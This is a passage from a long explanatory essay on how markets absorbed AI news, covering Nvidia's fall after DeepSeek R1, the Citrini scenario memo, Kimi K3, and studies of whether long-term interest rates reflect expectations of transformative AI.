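| 24 January | Nvidia's shares end the week higher; Emanuel starts writing |
| 25 January | 35 people are reading the essay in the morning and 1,500 at any moment by night |
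| 27 January | DeepSeek's app has overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American store; Nvidia falls 17% |

Readership jumped on Saturday after well-known investors, including Chamath Palihapitiya (1.8 million followers on X) and Naval Ravikant (2.6 million), shared the essay. A thread pointing to it drew 13 million views. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called it a "candidate for the most impactful short research report ever."

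### How much of the fall the essay explains

The essay spread over the same weekend as the news about the app, so an event study cannot separate their effects. The pattern of losses helps a little. Emanuel told MarketWatch that he was finally convinced when he saw that Nvidia's big customers were designing rival chips, all of which the Taiwanese company TSMC would manufacture. If that argument had driven the selling, Nvidia should have fallen while the companies that manufacture chips held up. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes a fall along the whole supply chain, including the manufacturers, and the main index of American semiconductor shares lost 9.1%. Those losses fit a simpler worry, found in the essay and in much other commentary that weekend, that AI companies would need fewer chips of any kind.

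Emanuel thinks the essay persuaded some Nvidia employees to sell shares they had held for years, because on Saturday night the city with the most readers was San Jose, near the company's headquarters. The square-root law from the Tokyo data suggests that such selling explains little of the fall. For a share that moves about 3% on a typical day, as Nvidia's did, selling a whole ordinary day's volume would lower the price by about 2.5%. A 17% fall would take roughly 45 days' volume. Most of the fall also happened before regular trading began, since the shares opened down 12.5%. Like the drop in Thiokol's price during the trading halt, the fall looks more like the result of many people revising their estimates at once than of one sale after another.

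The essay probably helped bring a month-old argument to fund managers' attention before Monday morning. Hedge funds certainly read it, since they paid Emanuel for phone calls during the rest of the week. But the app's success and the other analyses published that week would have led many of them to the same question anyway.

The worry about demand for chips turned out to be wrong, at least over the next eighteen months. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026, from $44 billion to $82 billion. Cheaper AI led people to use far more of it. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, rose about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026. By the following summer the shares were back above their 24 January price, so anyone who took Monday's fall as a signal to sell did badly.

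This doesn't prove the fall was a mistake. If investors thought cheap training would halve Nvidia's value, a 17% fall means they raised their estimate of the probability of cheap training by about 34 percentage points, while still thinking it less likely than not. The evidence was also weaker than it looked, because the $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts later doubted DeepSeek's claims about its costs.

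### Attention as an epidemic

In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) fitted a model of how disease spreads to posts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. They collected users from seventeen groups, such as AI researchers, opponents of AI, economists and marine biologists, and recorded who followed whom. They counted a user as "infected" for 24 hours after each post that mentioned DeepSeek.

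In the model, each user $i$ has a probability $S_i$ of not having joined the discussion yet, $I_i$ of being active in it, and $R_i$ of having dropped out. These change according to

$$\frac{dS_i}{dt} = -\beta S_i e_i - \mu S_i, \qquad \frac{dI_i}{dt} = \beta S_i e_i + \mu S_i - \gamma I_i, \qquad \frac{dR_i}{dt} = \gamma I_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the expected number of active accounts that user $i$ follows. There are two ways to join. Users can catch the topic from accounts they follow, at a rate $\beta$ for each active one, or they can hear of it elsewhere, at a rate $\mu$. They drop out at a rate $\gamma$. Huynh and colleagues estimated $\mu$ and $\gamma$ directly from the data, with a higher value of $\mu$ for the 24 hours of 27 January, and fitted only $\beta$. Their measure of how well the topic spreads through a group is

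$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\lambda_{\max}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of the network of follows, is larger when the network is denser. Above 1, a few active users can set off a growing discussion. Below 1, the discussion dies out unless outside news keeps feeding it.

| Group | Users who posted about DeepSeek | Outside influence on 27 January, compared with normal | Peak $R_0$ | Fit ($R^2$) |
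|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of AI | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 | 0.95 |
| Opponents of AI | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| Computer scientists | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 | 0.98 |
| Economists | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Geneticists | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 | 0.73 |

For the supporters of AI, $\lambda_{\max}$ was 49.3, so $\beta/\gamma$ was about 0.037, meaning an active account had roughly a 4% chance of drawing in any particular follower. For the geneticists the chance was about 0.3%, and nearly all their discussion came from outside news.

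The fits are less impressive than an $R^2$ of 0.95 suggests. The model restarts from the real data at the start of each time window, which can be as short as a day in busy periods, so it often has to predict only hours ahead. The model also assumes that users who drop out of the discussion never return. It counts returning users as new people, and in one group it overestimated the number of participants by a factor of 2.4.

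In almost every group with enough data, posting peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days after the start of 27 January, after Nvidia's shares had fallen. Only the groups closest to the technology, such as AI researchers and computer scientists, had posted slightly more in the days after R1 came out. For most of the others, the market's fall was part of the news, and Huynh and colleagues used it to help date the event. The share price had taken a month to respond to a technical paper, and its fall then led thousands of people to find out what DeepSeek was.

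The study did not measure trading, and a post that mentions DeepSeek may express any view of it. Emanuel's essay also seems to have spread mostly through a handful of accounts with millions of followers, rather than from person to person.

### Why give the argument away

In Kyle's model the informed trader hides what she knows, because others who learned it would compete away her profit. A trader with little capital has a reason to publish her evidence once she has placed her bet. Suppose a share trades at $100, she has good evidence that it is worth $80, and borrowing it to sell short costs 10% a year. If the price takes two years to fall that far, she pays about $20 in fees and makes nothing. If she publishes and the price falls within a week, the fees come to about 20 cents. She has too little money to move the price by selling, but the people who already own the shares can move it by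 selling theirs.

The economists Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian studied small short sellers who work this way. They found that the published reports led existing shareholders to sell, and that prices fell even where short selling was difficult or expensive. Publishing is therefore a way round the limits to arbitrage that nearly ruined Burry. The reports include evidence that readers can check, because readers know that the writer profits if the price falls and would not be persuaded by a bare assertion.

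The method favours arguments that are easy to explain. Sergey Kovbasyuk and Marco Pagano show in a theoretical model that an investor who has found several mispriced assets should publicise only one and put most of their money on it. The choice depends partly on how persuasive the case is. Several investors may all publicise the same small mispricing while a larger one goes uncorrected.

Emanuel doesn't fit the theory exactly, because he told MarketWatch that he had never held a short position in Nvidia. He made money from consulting instead. After the essay spread, he raised his fee to $500 an hour and then to $1,000, and hedge funds filled his week. A $100,000 bet against Nvidia on Friday would have made $17,000 on Monday, which he could earn from seventeen hours of calls at the higher rate with no risk of loss. By asking him questions, the funds could also learn things they couldn't learn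 from the price.

### A memo from 2028

Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday 22 February 2026. Its writers were James van Geelen, who runs Citrini, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. The essay, which its preface calls "a scenario, not a prediction," is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak.

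In the story, companies use AI to replace office workers and spend the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, sales fall, and companies cut more staff to protect their profits. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so the loss of well-paid jobs is especially damaging. Separately, AI agents that shop for people always look for the cheapest option. They don't default to the app on the home screen, which hurts the delivery company DoorDash, and they avoid card fees, which hurts Mastercard and American Express. Software companies then default on their loans, and the losses reach life insurers owned by investment firms such as KKR and Apollo.

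On Monday the S&P 500 lost 1.0%. KQ2, a local news site, reported that shares mentioned in the essay fell sharply and that American Express had its worst day since April. But President Trump had also raised a global tariff from 10% to 15% on Saturday. *Stock Market Update* (2026), a daily summary from Briefing.com, attributed IBM's fall to news that Anthropic's model Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language still used on many IBM machines. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, a report for the Associated Press, blamed tariffs and worries about AI and did not mention Citrini.

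| Company | Named in the essay | Change on 23 February | Other news that reporters linked to the company or its industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKR | yes | −8.9% | A rival fund had restricted withdrawals |
| Capital One | yes | −8.8% | |
| American Express | yes | −7.2% | |
| DoorDash | yes | −6.6% | |
| Blue Owl | yes | −3.4% | It was the fund that had restricted withdrawals |
| IBM | no | −13.1% | Claude and COBOL |
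| CrowdStrike | no | −9.8% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| Expedia | no | −7.4% | |
| Ares Management | no | −7.0% | The same worries as KKR |
| Williams-Sonoma | no | −6.0% | Tariffs |

Companies the essay didn't name fell about as much as those it did, so being named made little difference. Investors had been selling shares in software companies and their lenders for weeks, and Blue Owl had already lost more than a quarter of its value that year. The card companies are the best evidence for the essay's influence. They don't sell software or import goods, and *Stock Market Update* attributes their fall to fears that AI would slow spending by high earners, which is what the essay argued.

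The timing is consistent with people needing some hours to read the essay's argument and pass it on. Both the essay and the tariff were public before trading began, yet Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before it fell. By early afternoon, Mastercard was down 6.3% and Visa nearly 4.5%, according to Invezz's *Citrini's 'thought exercise' on AI sparks selloff in Visa, DoorDash, others*. Burry had mentioned the essay on X.

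### Insight or attention

The essay contained little new data. Its news reports, dated 2026 to 2028, were invented, and its figures on spending and lending were already available. *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, by the economist Paul Krugman, compares the essay to a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion that frightened listeners who took it for news. Krugman notes that the broadcast occasionally told its audience that it was a drama, much as Citrini's preface did. The comparison is limited because the people who sold American Express did not think the invented events had already happened.

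A scenario can offer insight without data. Someone who thought of AI as a problem for software companies might never have asked what happens to a credit card company when its well-paid customers lose their jobs. Answering that question means reasoning from known evidence to a new conclusion, as a golf analyst might have reasoned from evidence about Callaway to a conclusion about Coastcast.

The size of the falls gives a rough check on what investors had concluded. American Express lost about six percentage points more than the market. Even if the crisis in the essay would make its shares worthless, investors would have had to raise their estimate of the chance of the crisis by about six percentage points in a day to justify that fall. If the crisis would only halve the shares' value, they would have had to raise it by about twelve. The S&P 500 loses 38% in the scenario, so even if the essay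 had caused all of Monday's 1.0% fall in the index, which it surely didn't, investors would have raised the chance by less than three points. They therefore marked down the card companies by at least twice as much as their view of the economy would justify.

Some of the difference is reasonable, since shopping agents could cut card fees without any recession. The rest looks like an effect of attention. A vivid story about a particular company gives its shareholders a reason to sell that day, while an equally exposed company outside the story may keep its price for a time. Front-page coverage had a similar effect on EntreMed, but it raised the share price.

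The best-known reply came within days from Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers in the United States, and *Fortune* covered it in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) relies on current data, unlike the essay. Advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and the share of workers using AI every day was steady. The reply also argues that replacing office workers on a large scale would need far more computing power, which would raise the cost of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks.

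It also argues that output cannot surge while demand collapses, because national accounts count everything produced as bought by somebody. That is a fair objection to the essay's early chapters, where output booms without reaching ordinary households, unless investment in AI makes up the shortfall in demand, as the essay implies. It doesn't apply to the later chapters, where output itself falls. The data on jobs are also weaker evidence than they seem, since the essay dates most of its damage to 2027 and itself says that little had happened by February 2026. The two sides mainly disagreed about how fast companies would adopt AI, and one day's share prices could not show which side was right.

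At the end of April, the same Citadel strategist saw early signs that investors were giving up the idea of mass displacement for a more nuanced view (Flight, 2026, *The Economics of Intelligence*). Flight also thought recent prices showed that investors had underestimated how much computing power AI would need, nearly the opposite of the conclusion that had driven down Nvidia's share price fifteen months earlier.

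### Kimi K3, July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a widely used index of model ability. Taboga compares the reactions to this release and DeepSeek's.

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after release | a week | almost none |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| American semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
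| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI company) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Chinese AI company) | not listed | −35.1% |

The faster reaction suggests that investors had learned to watch for such releases, and so does the fall in IBM's shares in February on the day of an announcement about Claude. Investors may also have learned something about chips, since Nvidia fell far less the second time, after eighteen months in which cheap models had coincided with rising sales.

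But the two models were different news for investors. R1's output cost $2.19 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against $60 for OpenAI's closest model. K3's cost $15, against $30 for OpenAI's best, and it used so many tokens that a standard set of tests cost only 29% less to run. Investors could infer little about the world's demand for chips from a model at nearly the going price. But they could see in an afternoon that Zhipu, whose model had led among those that anyone can download, had a stronger competitor, whereas getting from a training cost to the demand for chips takes several steps. The market might therefore have reacted faster to K3 even if investors had learned nothing since R1.

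Taboga chose the dates by following market commentary, so the window for R1 starts four days after its release and the window for K3 starts the day before its release. Nvidia's shares rose in the week R1 came out, so the measured fall would be smaller if the window included that week. In July 2026 investors were also reacting to company earnings, a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore treats the figures as descriptions, not as estimates of what either release caused.

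*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses a larger sample. It sorts companies by how closely their shares move with an index of AI-related shares, and follows them around the main releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed, and the gap widened more quickly around releases. But an important part of it built up in ordinary weeks, with no launch or famous essay to explain the price moves.

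## Long-term interest rates and transformative AI, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted *AGI and the EMH* on the Effective Altruism Forum. (The initials stand for artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis.) Many of the forum's readers expected AI to overtake people within a few decades, and some expected it to kill everyone. The three researchers argued that long-term interest rates would be very high if investors shared either expectation. Rates were low, so investors apparently shared neither.

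If the argument is right, anyone can find out what the market expects of AI by looking up long-term interest rates, without reading anything about AI. Critics replied that those rates might not reflect any thinking about AI.

The *real interest rate* is what a lender earns after inflation. Governments borrow by selling bonds, and a bond's *yield* is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to the end, so yields fall when bond prices rise. US government bonds are called Treasuries. Payments on one kind, TIPS, rise with inflation, so their yield is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate.

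### Why people who expect upheaval would save less

People save so that they can spend later. Someone who expects to be far richer next year has little reason to go without anything now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people thought this way, few would lend, and borrowers would have to offer more interest. The standard formula, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, derive in a slightly different notation, is

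$$r \approx \rho + m + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 s^2$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is impatience, $m$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is expected consumption growth, and $\gamma$ is how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living to an uneven one. The last term, in which $s^2$ is the variance of growth, lowers the rate because people who are unsure of their future save as a precaution.

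A common assumption is that $\gamma = 1$, which means that a dollar is worth half as much to people who spend twice as much. With impatience of 1% a year, the exact version for a one-year loan is

$$\frac{1}{1+r} = 0.99 \times \text{the average of } \frac{1}{1+g}$$

where a future in which everyone is dead counts as zero in the average.

| What people expect of next year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
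| Consumption grows 2% | 3.0% |
| Consumption grows 30% | 31% |
| 10% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 14.5% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 2% | 5.3% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth, 3% chance of losing 40% of one's consumption, otherwise 2% growth | 3.1% |

The first two rows are Chow and colleagues' example. They take growth of 30% a year as the benchmark for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The last row shows that a small chance of personal ruin can cancel the effect of a larger chance of a boom.

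Inflation-linked bonds give some evidence that people behave this way. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have been followed by faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. But the periods overlap and the four economies move together, so there are fewer independent observations than data points. None of these countries has grown at anything like 30% a year, so the argument extends the pattern far beyond the data.

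*Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* argues that either rapid growth or a danger to humanity would raise long-term real rates, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026). The latest version dates from June 2026. A December 2024 version used data from many countries to argue that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates, according to the abstract reprinted on the blog Climateer Investing (2025).

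There is hardly any direct evidence on how the risk of extinction affects saving and investment, so researchers look instead at people who learn how long they are likely to live. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less, but they don't show how much this would affect a whole country's interest rate.

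### How much the low rates ruled out

In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%. The 30-year real rate in the United States rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year. Real rates never went above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used.

They then worked out what rates should have been. Their model starts with growth of 1.8% a year. Each year there is some chance that transformative AI arrives, and if it does, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. Without AI the model gives a real rate of 2.8%, which is already too high, so they look at how much AI adds to the rate.

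| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

In the model, the predicted interest rate depends little on whether the AI is friendly. The rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance of extinction, given that AI arrives, goes from 0% to 100%. After ten years of 30% annual growth, people would be nearly fourteen times richer, so an extra dollar would mean about a fourteenth as much to them. For someone in 2023, saving for that future is nearly as unattractive as saving for one in which nobody is alive to spend the money.

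The bottom rows of the table support the strongest part of the argument, that investors as a group were not expecting transformative AI within ten years. Real rates did not rise by anything like 6.5 or 13 points. The additions in the top rows, half a point or one point, would be invisible among other movements in rates. The 30-year real rate rose by two points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. The rates were therefore consistent with investors giving transformative AI a one in five chance by 2043, which most people would call taking it seriously.

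### Traders who had not thought about it

Forum readers objected that a price combines only the thinking traders have done. If hardly anyone who trades 30-year bonds had considered whether AI might transform the economy, the yield could not reflect their views on it. A low rate would then look the same whether investors had rejected the idea or had never heard of it.

The earlier cases lend this some support. EntreMed's shares took five months to respond to a *Nature* cover story, and analysts kept recommending Coastcast after its main customer had announced its troubles. The arguments about AI were just as public in January 2023, but much less familiar to bond traders. Chow and colleagues cite the Challenger explosion and Alchian's lithium shares as signs that markets are "eerily good" at such things. In both cases, traders were choosing among a few companies and would soon find out whether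 they were right, whereas bond traders have no short list of possible futures for 2050.

Investors who had thought about transformative AI might still have arrived at the same low rate. In a survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050, while the median economist expected it after 2070. Bond investors probably listen to economists more than to computer scientists. If so, the price reflected the economists' opinion, and someone who wanted to know whether the economists were right would learn nothing from it.

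The reply to all this is that a mistake this large would be an enormous opportunity to profit. If real rates ought to be three points higher, American government bonds were badly overpriced. Chow and colleagues estimate that the average bond in private hands loses about 4% of its value for each point that rates rise, so a rise of three points would take about 12%, or $2 trillion, off a market worth $17 trillion. Counting only the losses on bonds with more than ten years to run, they arrive at $1 trillion. One large hedge fund that had heard the argument would be enough to start the selling. The critics need to explain why no fund sold, or why its selling made no difference.

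### Winnings that nobody can spend

One explanation is that the bet is a poor one even for someone who is sure of being right. Someone who shorts long-term bonds makes money if rates rise before transformative AI arrives. If rates rise only when it arrives, the profit comes when everyone is dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. By contrast, Burry bet that loans would fail in a particular half-year, after which he could spend the proceeds in an ordinary world.

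Holding the position is also risky. When rates fall by one point, a fund that has sold 20-year inflation-linked bonds short loses more than 20%, and a fund using borrowed money can lose everything. Limits to arbitrage nearly ruined Burry after two years, and a fund holding this position would face them for ten or twenty years.

Chow and colleagues answer that people who refuse the bet on these grounds must think AI will go from harmless to overwhelming too suddenly for the market to notice in time. If investors could see what was coming even a couple of years ahead, rates would rise, and those who had bet early would have time to enjoy the money. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a gradual transition. It is weaker against people who expect a sudden one, as many of the post's readers did.

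A believer can also borrow now and spend more, which pays off even if other investors never come to agree. Somebody who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year expects to repay only half of what he owes, so any interest rate below 100% looks cheap to him. But one household's spending cannot move a country's interest rate. If investors with 1% of all wealth became convinced and doubled their spending, the increase would equal about 1% of total consumption. A small rise in rates would be enough to make everyone else cut back by that much.

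The mechanism that brings a conclusion into a share price works badly for a conclusion about transformative AI and long-term interest rates. In Kyle's model, a single informed trader is enough, because the truth soon comes out and he profits. Long-term rates move by the amount the conclusion implies only if most people who own wealth accept it.

Believers could also buy shares instead of bonds. The appendix *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* argues that interest rates are a better gauge. A chance of extinction lowers the value of shares, and faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so shares as a whole could rise or fall. A reader of the appendix replied that he was talking about chipmakers, not shares as a whole, and that chipmakers would probably outperform the average investment if investors began to expect rapid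 growth. From the start of 2023 to January 2025, Nvidia's shares rose almost tenfold.

For someone with strong views on AI, that was a much better trade than shorting bonds, and it required neither borrowed money nor a long wait. The people best placed to correct the bond price therefore had a reason to put their capital elsewhere. Their gains also show that share prices at the start of 2023 did not reflect a great deal about AI, although the missing information concerned a boom in spending on chips and not necessarily transformative AI.

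### Beliefs that leave the rate low

Investors could also have thought carefully about AI, expected a great deal from it, and still accepted 1.6%. In the last row of the first table, a 3% chance of losing 40% of one's consumption offsets a 10% chance of a boom, because losing money hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. Someone who expects AI either to make the country rich or to take his job has good reason to save. Low rates alone therefore cannot establish an upper limit on the probability that investors assign to explosive growth.

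Chow and colleagues tested a milder risk, a 20% chance by 2053 that the economy would stop growing. AI still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points in their model, but stagnation is much less severe than a 40% loss. They also argue that inequality matters less than it seems, because bond prices reflect the wishes of the wealthy more than those of the poor. If only a small elite expected to become extremely rich, its reluctance to save would still push rates up.

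Two other exceptions are theoretical. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of a point made by the economist Philip Trammell. If growth brings new things to buy, such as a cure for ageing, money could be as valuable to a rich person in 2050 as to a poorer one today, so people would still have reason to save. The same holds if people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours. Neither exception applies to expected extinction, which raises the rate in every model they examine.

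### Yields around thirty model releases

A price that reflects no thinking about AI should not respond to news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Maryam Farboodi of Cornell used this to test whether bond investors were paying attention to AI. The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

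For each release, they looked at the 30 trading days before and the 30 after. Because these windows overlap, they used a regression that attributes each day's change in yields to every nearby release. They also repeated the analysis with 15 trading days on either side. To check whether the result could be due to chance, they reran the analysis 5,000 times with dates picked at random from the same calendar years.

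Yields fell around the release of new AI models. On a simple average, yields at some maturities dropped by more than ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the decline lasted for weeks. It began ten to fifteen days before the release, perhaps because outside experts often get to try a model early. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) and corporate bonds also fell.

They then used Metaculus forecasts to sort the releases. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table gives the probability that random dates would have produced a change at least as extreme, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

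| Releases | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 that brought the forecast closer | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 that pushed it further away | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The pattern in the second row is hard to dismiss as chance, and it counts against the idea that bond investors never think about AI. But the 0.7% figure overstates the strength of the evidence. A second test, which does not assume that release dates are random, gives 3% for the short window and 12% for the long one. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025. With windows of 61 trading days, an average day that year fell inside about four windows, which leaves few days outside any window for comparison. One release date, 14 March 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, when investors were rushing into Treasuries for reasons unrelated to AI. Leaving out any two or three dates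 did not reverse the result, but leaving out some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

The finding has also changed since the study first appeared in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. According to MIT Sloan, that version covered 15 releases by five laboratories, including DeepSeek. It too found that yields fell, and the natural interpretation was that investors did not expect AI to raise consumption growth. The newer version adds a year of releases, leaves DeepSeek out of the main sample, separates good news from bad, and treats lower expected growth as only one of several explanations.

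The simplest explanation for the fall in yields leads to strange conclusions. Under the theory behind the interest-rate argument, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth, or think extinction or limitless abundance less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average model release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected growth or 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

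For the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance to fall by 2.93 points, as the second figure implies, it must have started at 2.93% or higher, which adds up to at least 59% over thirty years. Investors in late 2022 would have had to think one of these outcomes more likely than not within three decades, then abandon that view during three years of rapid AI progress. But Chow and colleagues cited the low rates of 2022 as evidence that investors expected neither outcome. The growth figure is also hard to believe, since it would leave expected growth at about half a percent a year. Both figures are less implausible if expectations recovered between releases, which an event study would not detect.

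### One fall in yields, several explanations

Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron interpret the same fall in yields as good news about growth in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). Taxes pay the government's debts, and tax revenue rises at least as fast as the economy, while most spending rises more slowly. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, when growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending such as pensions. Faster growth therefore makes Treasuries safer, so investors accept a lower yield on them.

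They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points. The early version of the release study found that yields fell nine basis points over fifteen days, so by their arithmetic the average release raised expected growth by a little over 0.01 points. That rise is small enough to believe, whereas the other model implied a fall of 0.049 points from the same movement in yields.

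The argument is weakest on politics. Congress responded to the budget surpluses of the late 1990s with tax cuts in 2001 and 2003, and bondholders would gain nothing from a windfall that went to voters. The valuation also depends entirely on the distant future, because the budget office's forecasts imply a government deficit, in present-value terms, over the next thirty years.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for evidence for this explanation in credit default swaps on American government debt, the same kind of insurance that Burry bought on mortgage bonds. If AI made the debt safer, the price of insuring it should have dropped around the releases, but they found no strong pattern. Kung, Paron and Lustig, however, expect yields to fall mainly through lower inflation and a smaller reward for holding long-term bonds, and default swaps do not insure against changes in either. The fall in TIPS yields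 is harder for them to explain, because lower expected inflation cannot account for it.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, reached opposite conclusions in two papers a year apart. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he assumes that households with more wealth when AI arrives will control more of the AI. Households therefore compete to accumulate capital, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In his 2026 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero. The gains go to people who own shares. Those who hold safe bonds expect to earn less from their work, so they save more. Ricardo Caballero of MIT gets a similar result through a different mechanism, in which shareholders save much of what they gain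 and some of the savings go into bonds.

Both explanations depend on good AI news making shareholders richer. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved unusually around the releases. Share prices are volatile enough that they could have missed a modest gain, and a broader study of AI-related shares found that the most exposed companies outperformed by more around launches. Still, the share price data do not clearly show the gains in wealth.

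*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added models that anyone can download, covering 47 releases, 23 open and 24 closed. The 30-year yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points after closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 after open ones, a pattern that none of the theories above predicted. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more firms to borrow and invest, or that investors expect the two kinds of model to spread the gains from AI differently.

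If the firms' borrowing explains the pattern, we may learn more from yields about who is raising money this year than about the distant future. The pattern may also be partly luck. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away, the split that mattered most to Andrews and Farboodi. A few dozen events can be divided in many ways, and neither study's statistics can account for divisions that other researchers might have tried. The two studies' samples also overlap, so they are closer to two analyses of one episode than to two independent tests.

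Someone who knows only that yields fell cannot choose between these accounts. Yields reflect expected growth, fear of extinction, precautionary saving, the distribution of gains, inflation and the state of the government's finances, and AI could affect all of them. In Hayek's example, tin users needed to know only the price, because they should use less tin whatever had made it scarce. Here the right response depends on the cause, since one explanation is a reason to expect stagnation and another a reason to expect a boom.

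### Rates in 2026

Real rates have risen since the argument began. On 31 March 2026, Halperin said in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Beckworth, 2026) that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. In May the ordinary 30-year yield, which includes compensation for inflation, reached its highest level since 2007, but it had fallen somewhat by early June.

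The rise, like the falls around model releases, has several possible explanations. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts attributed it to inflation, changing expectations of the Federal Reserve, and borrowing by technology companies, which had raised $250 billion so far that year. A Reuters columnist attributed it to a long surge in productivity. Kevin Warsh, then about to take over as chair of the Federal Reserve, expected AI to lower inflation and make room for rate cuts. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* (2026) reported that bond investors seemed to disagree.

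Companies' spending plans also provide evidence about expectations. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025 and forecasts that they would spend about twice as much in 2026. Firms that spend on this scale risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so their managers presumably expect rapid growth. Managers can be wrong too, but they have studied the question, which bond traders may not have done.

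Between the end of 2022 and March 2026 the 30-year real rate rose by about 1.15 points. In the 2023 model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add almost exactly that much. Halperin attributes most of the increase since the pandemic to the fight against inflation, and thinks that borrowing for data centres has probably added something. He still considers rates far too low for investors to be expecting growth of 30% a year soon. He told Beckworth that growth of 5% would be astounding, and that it would be hard to detect in interest rates.

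## Index funds: what happens when more investors take prices as given

An *index fund* buys shares of every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500, usually in proportion to each company's market value. It buys a company's shares when the company joins the list and sells them when it leaves, whatever the price. People who hold an index fund have chosen not to think about any of the companies in it, which makes index funds the largest case of investors deliberately following prices. If prices are informative because some people do research, each person who gives up research and relies on the price may make it slightly less informative.

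### What research has to earn

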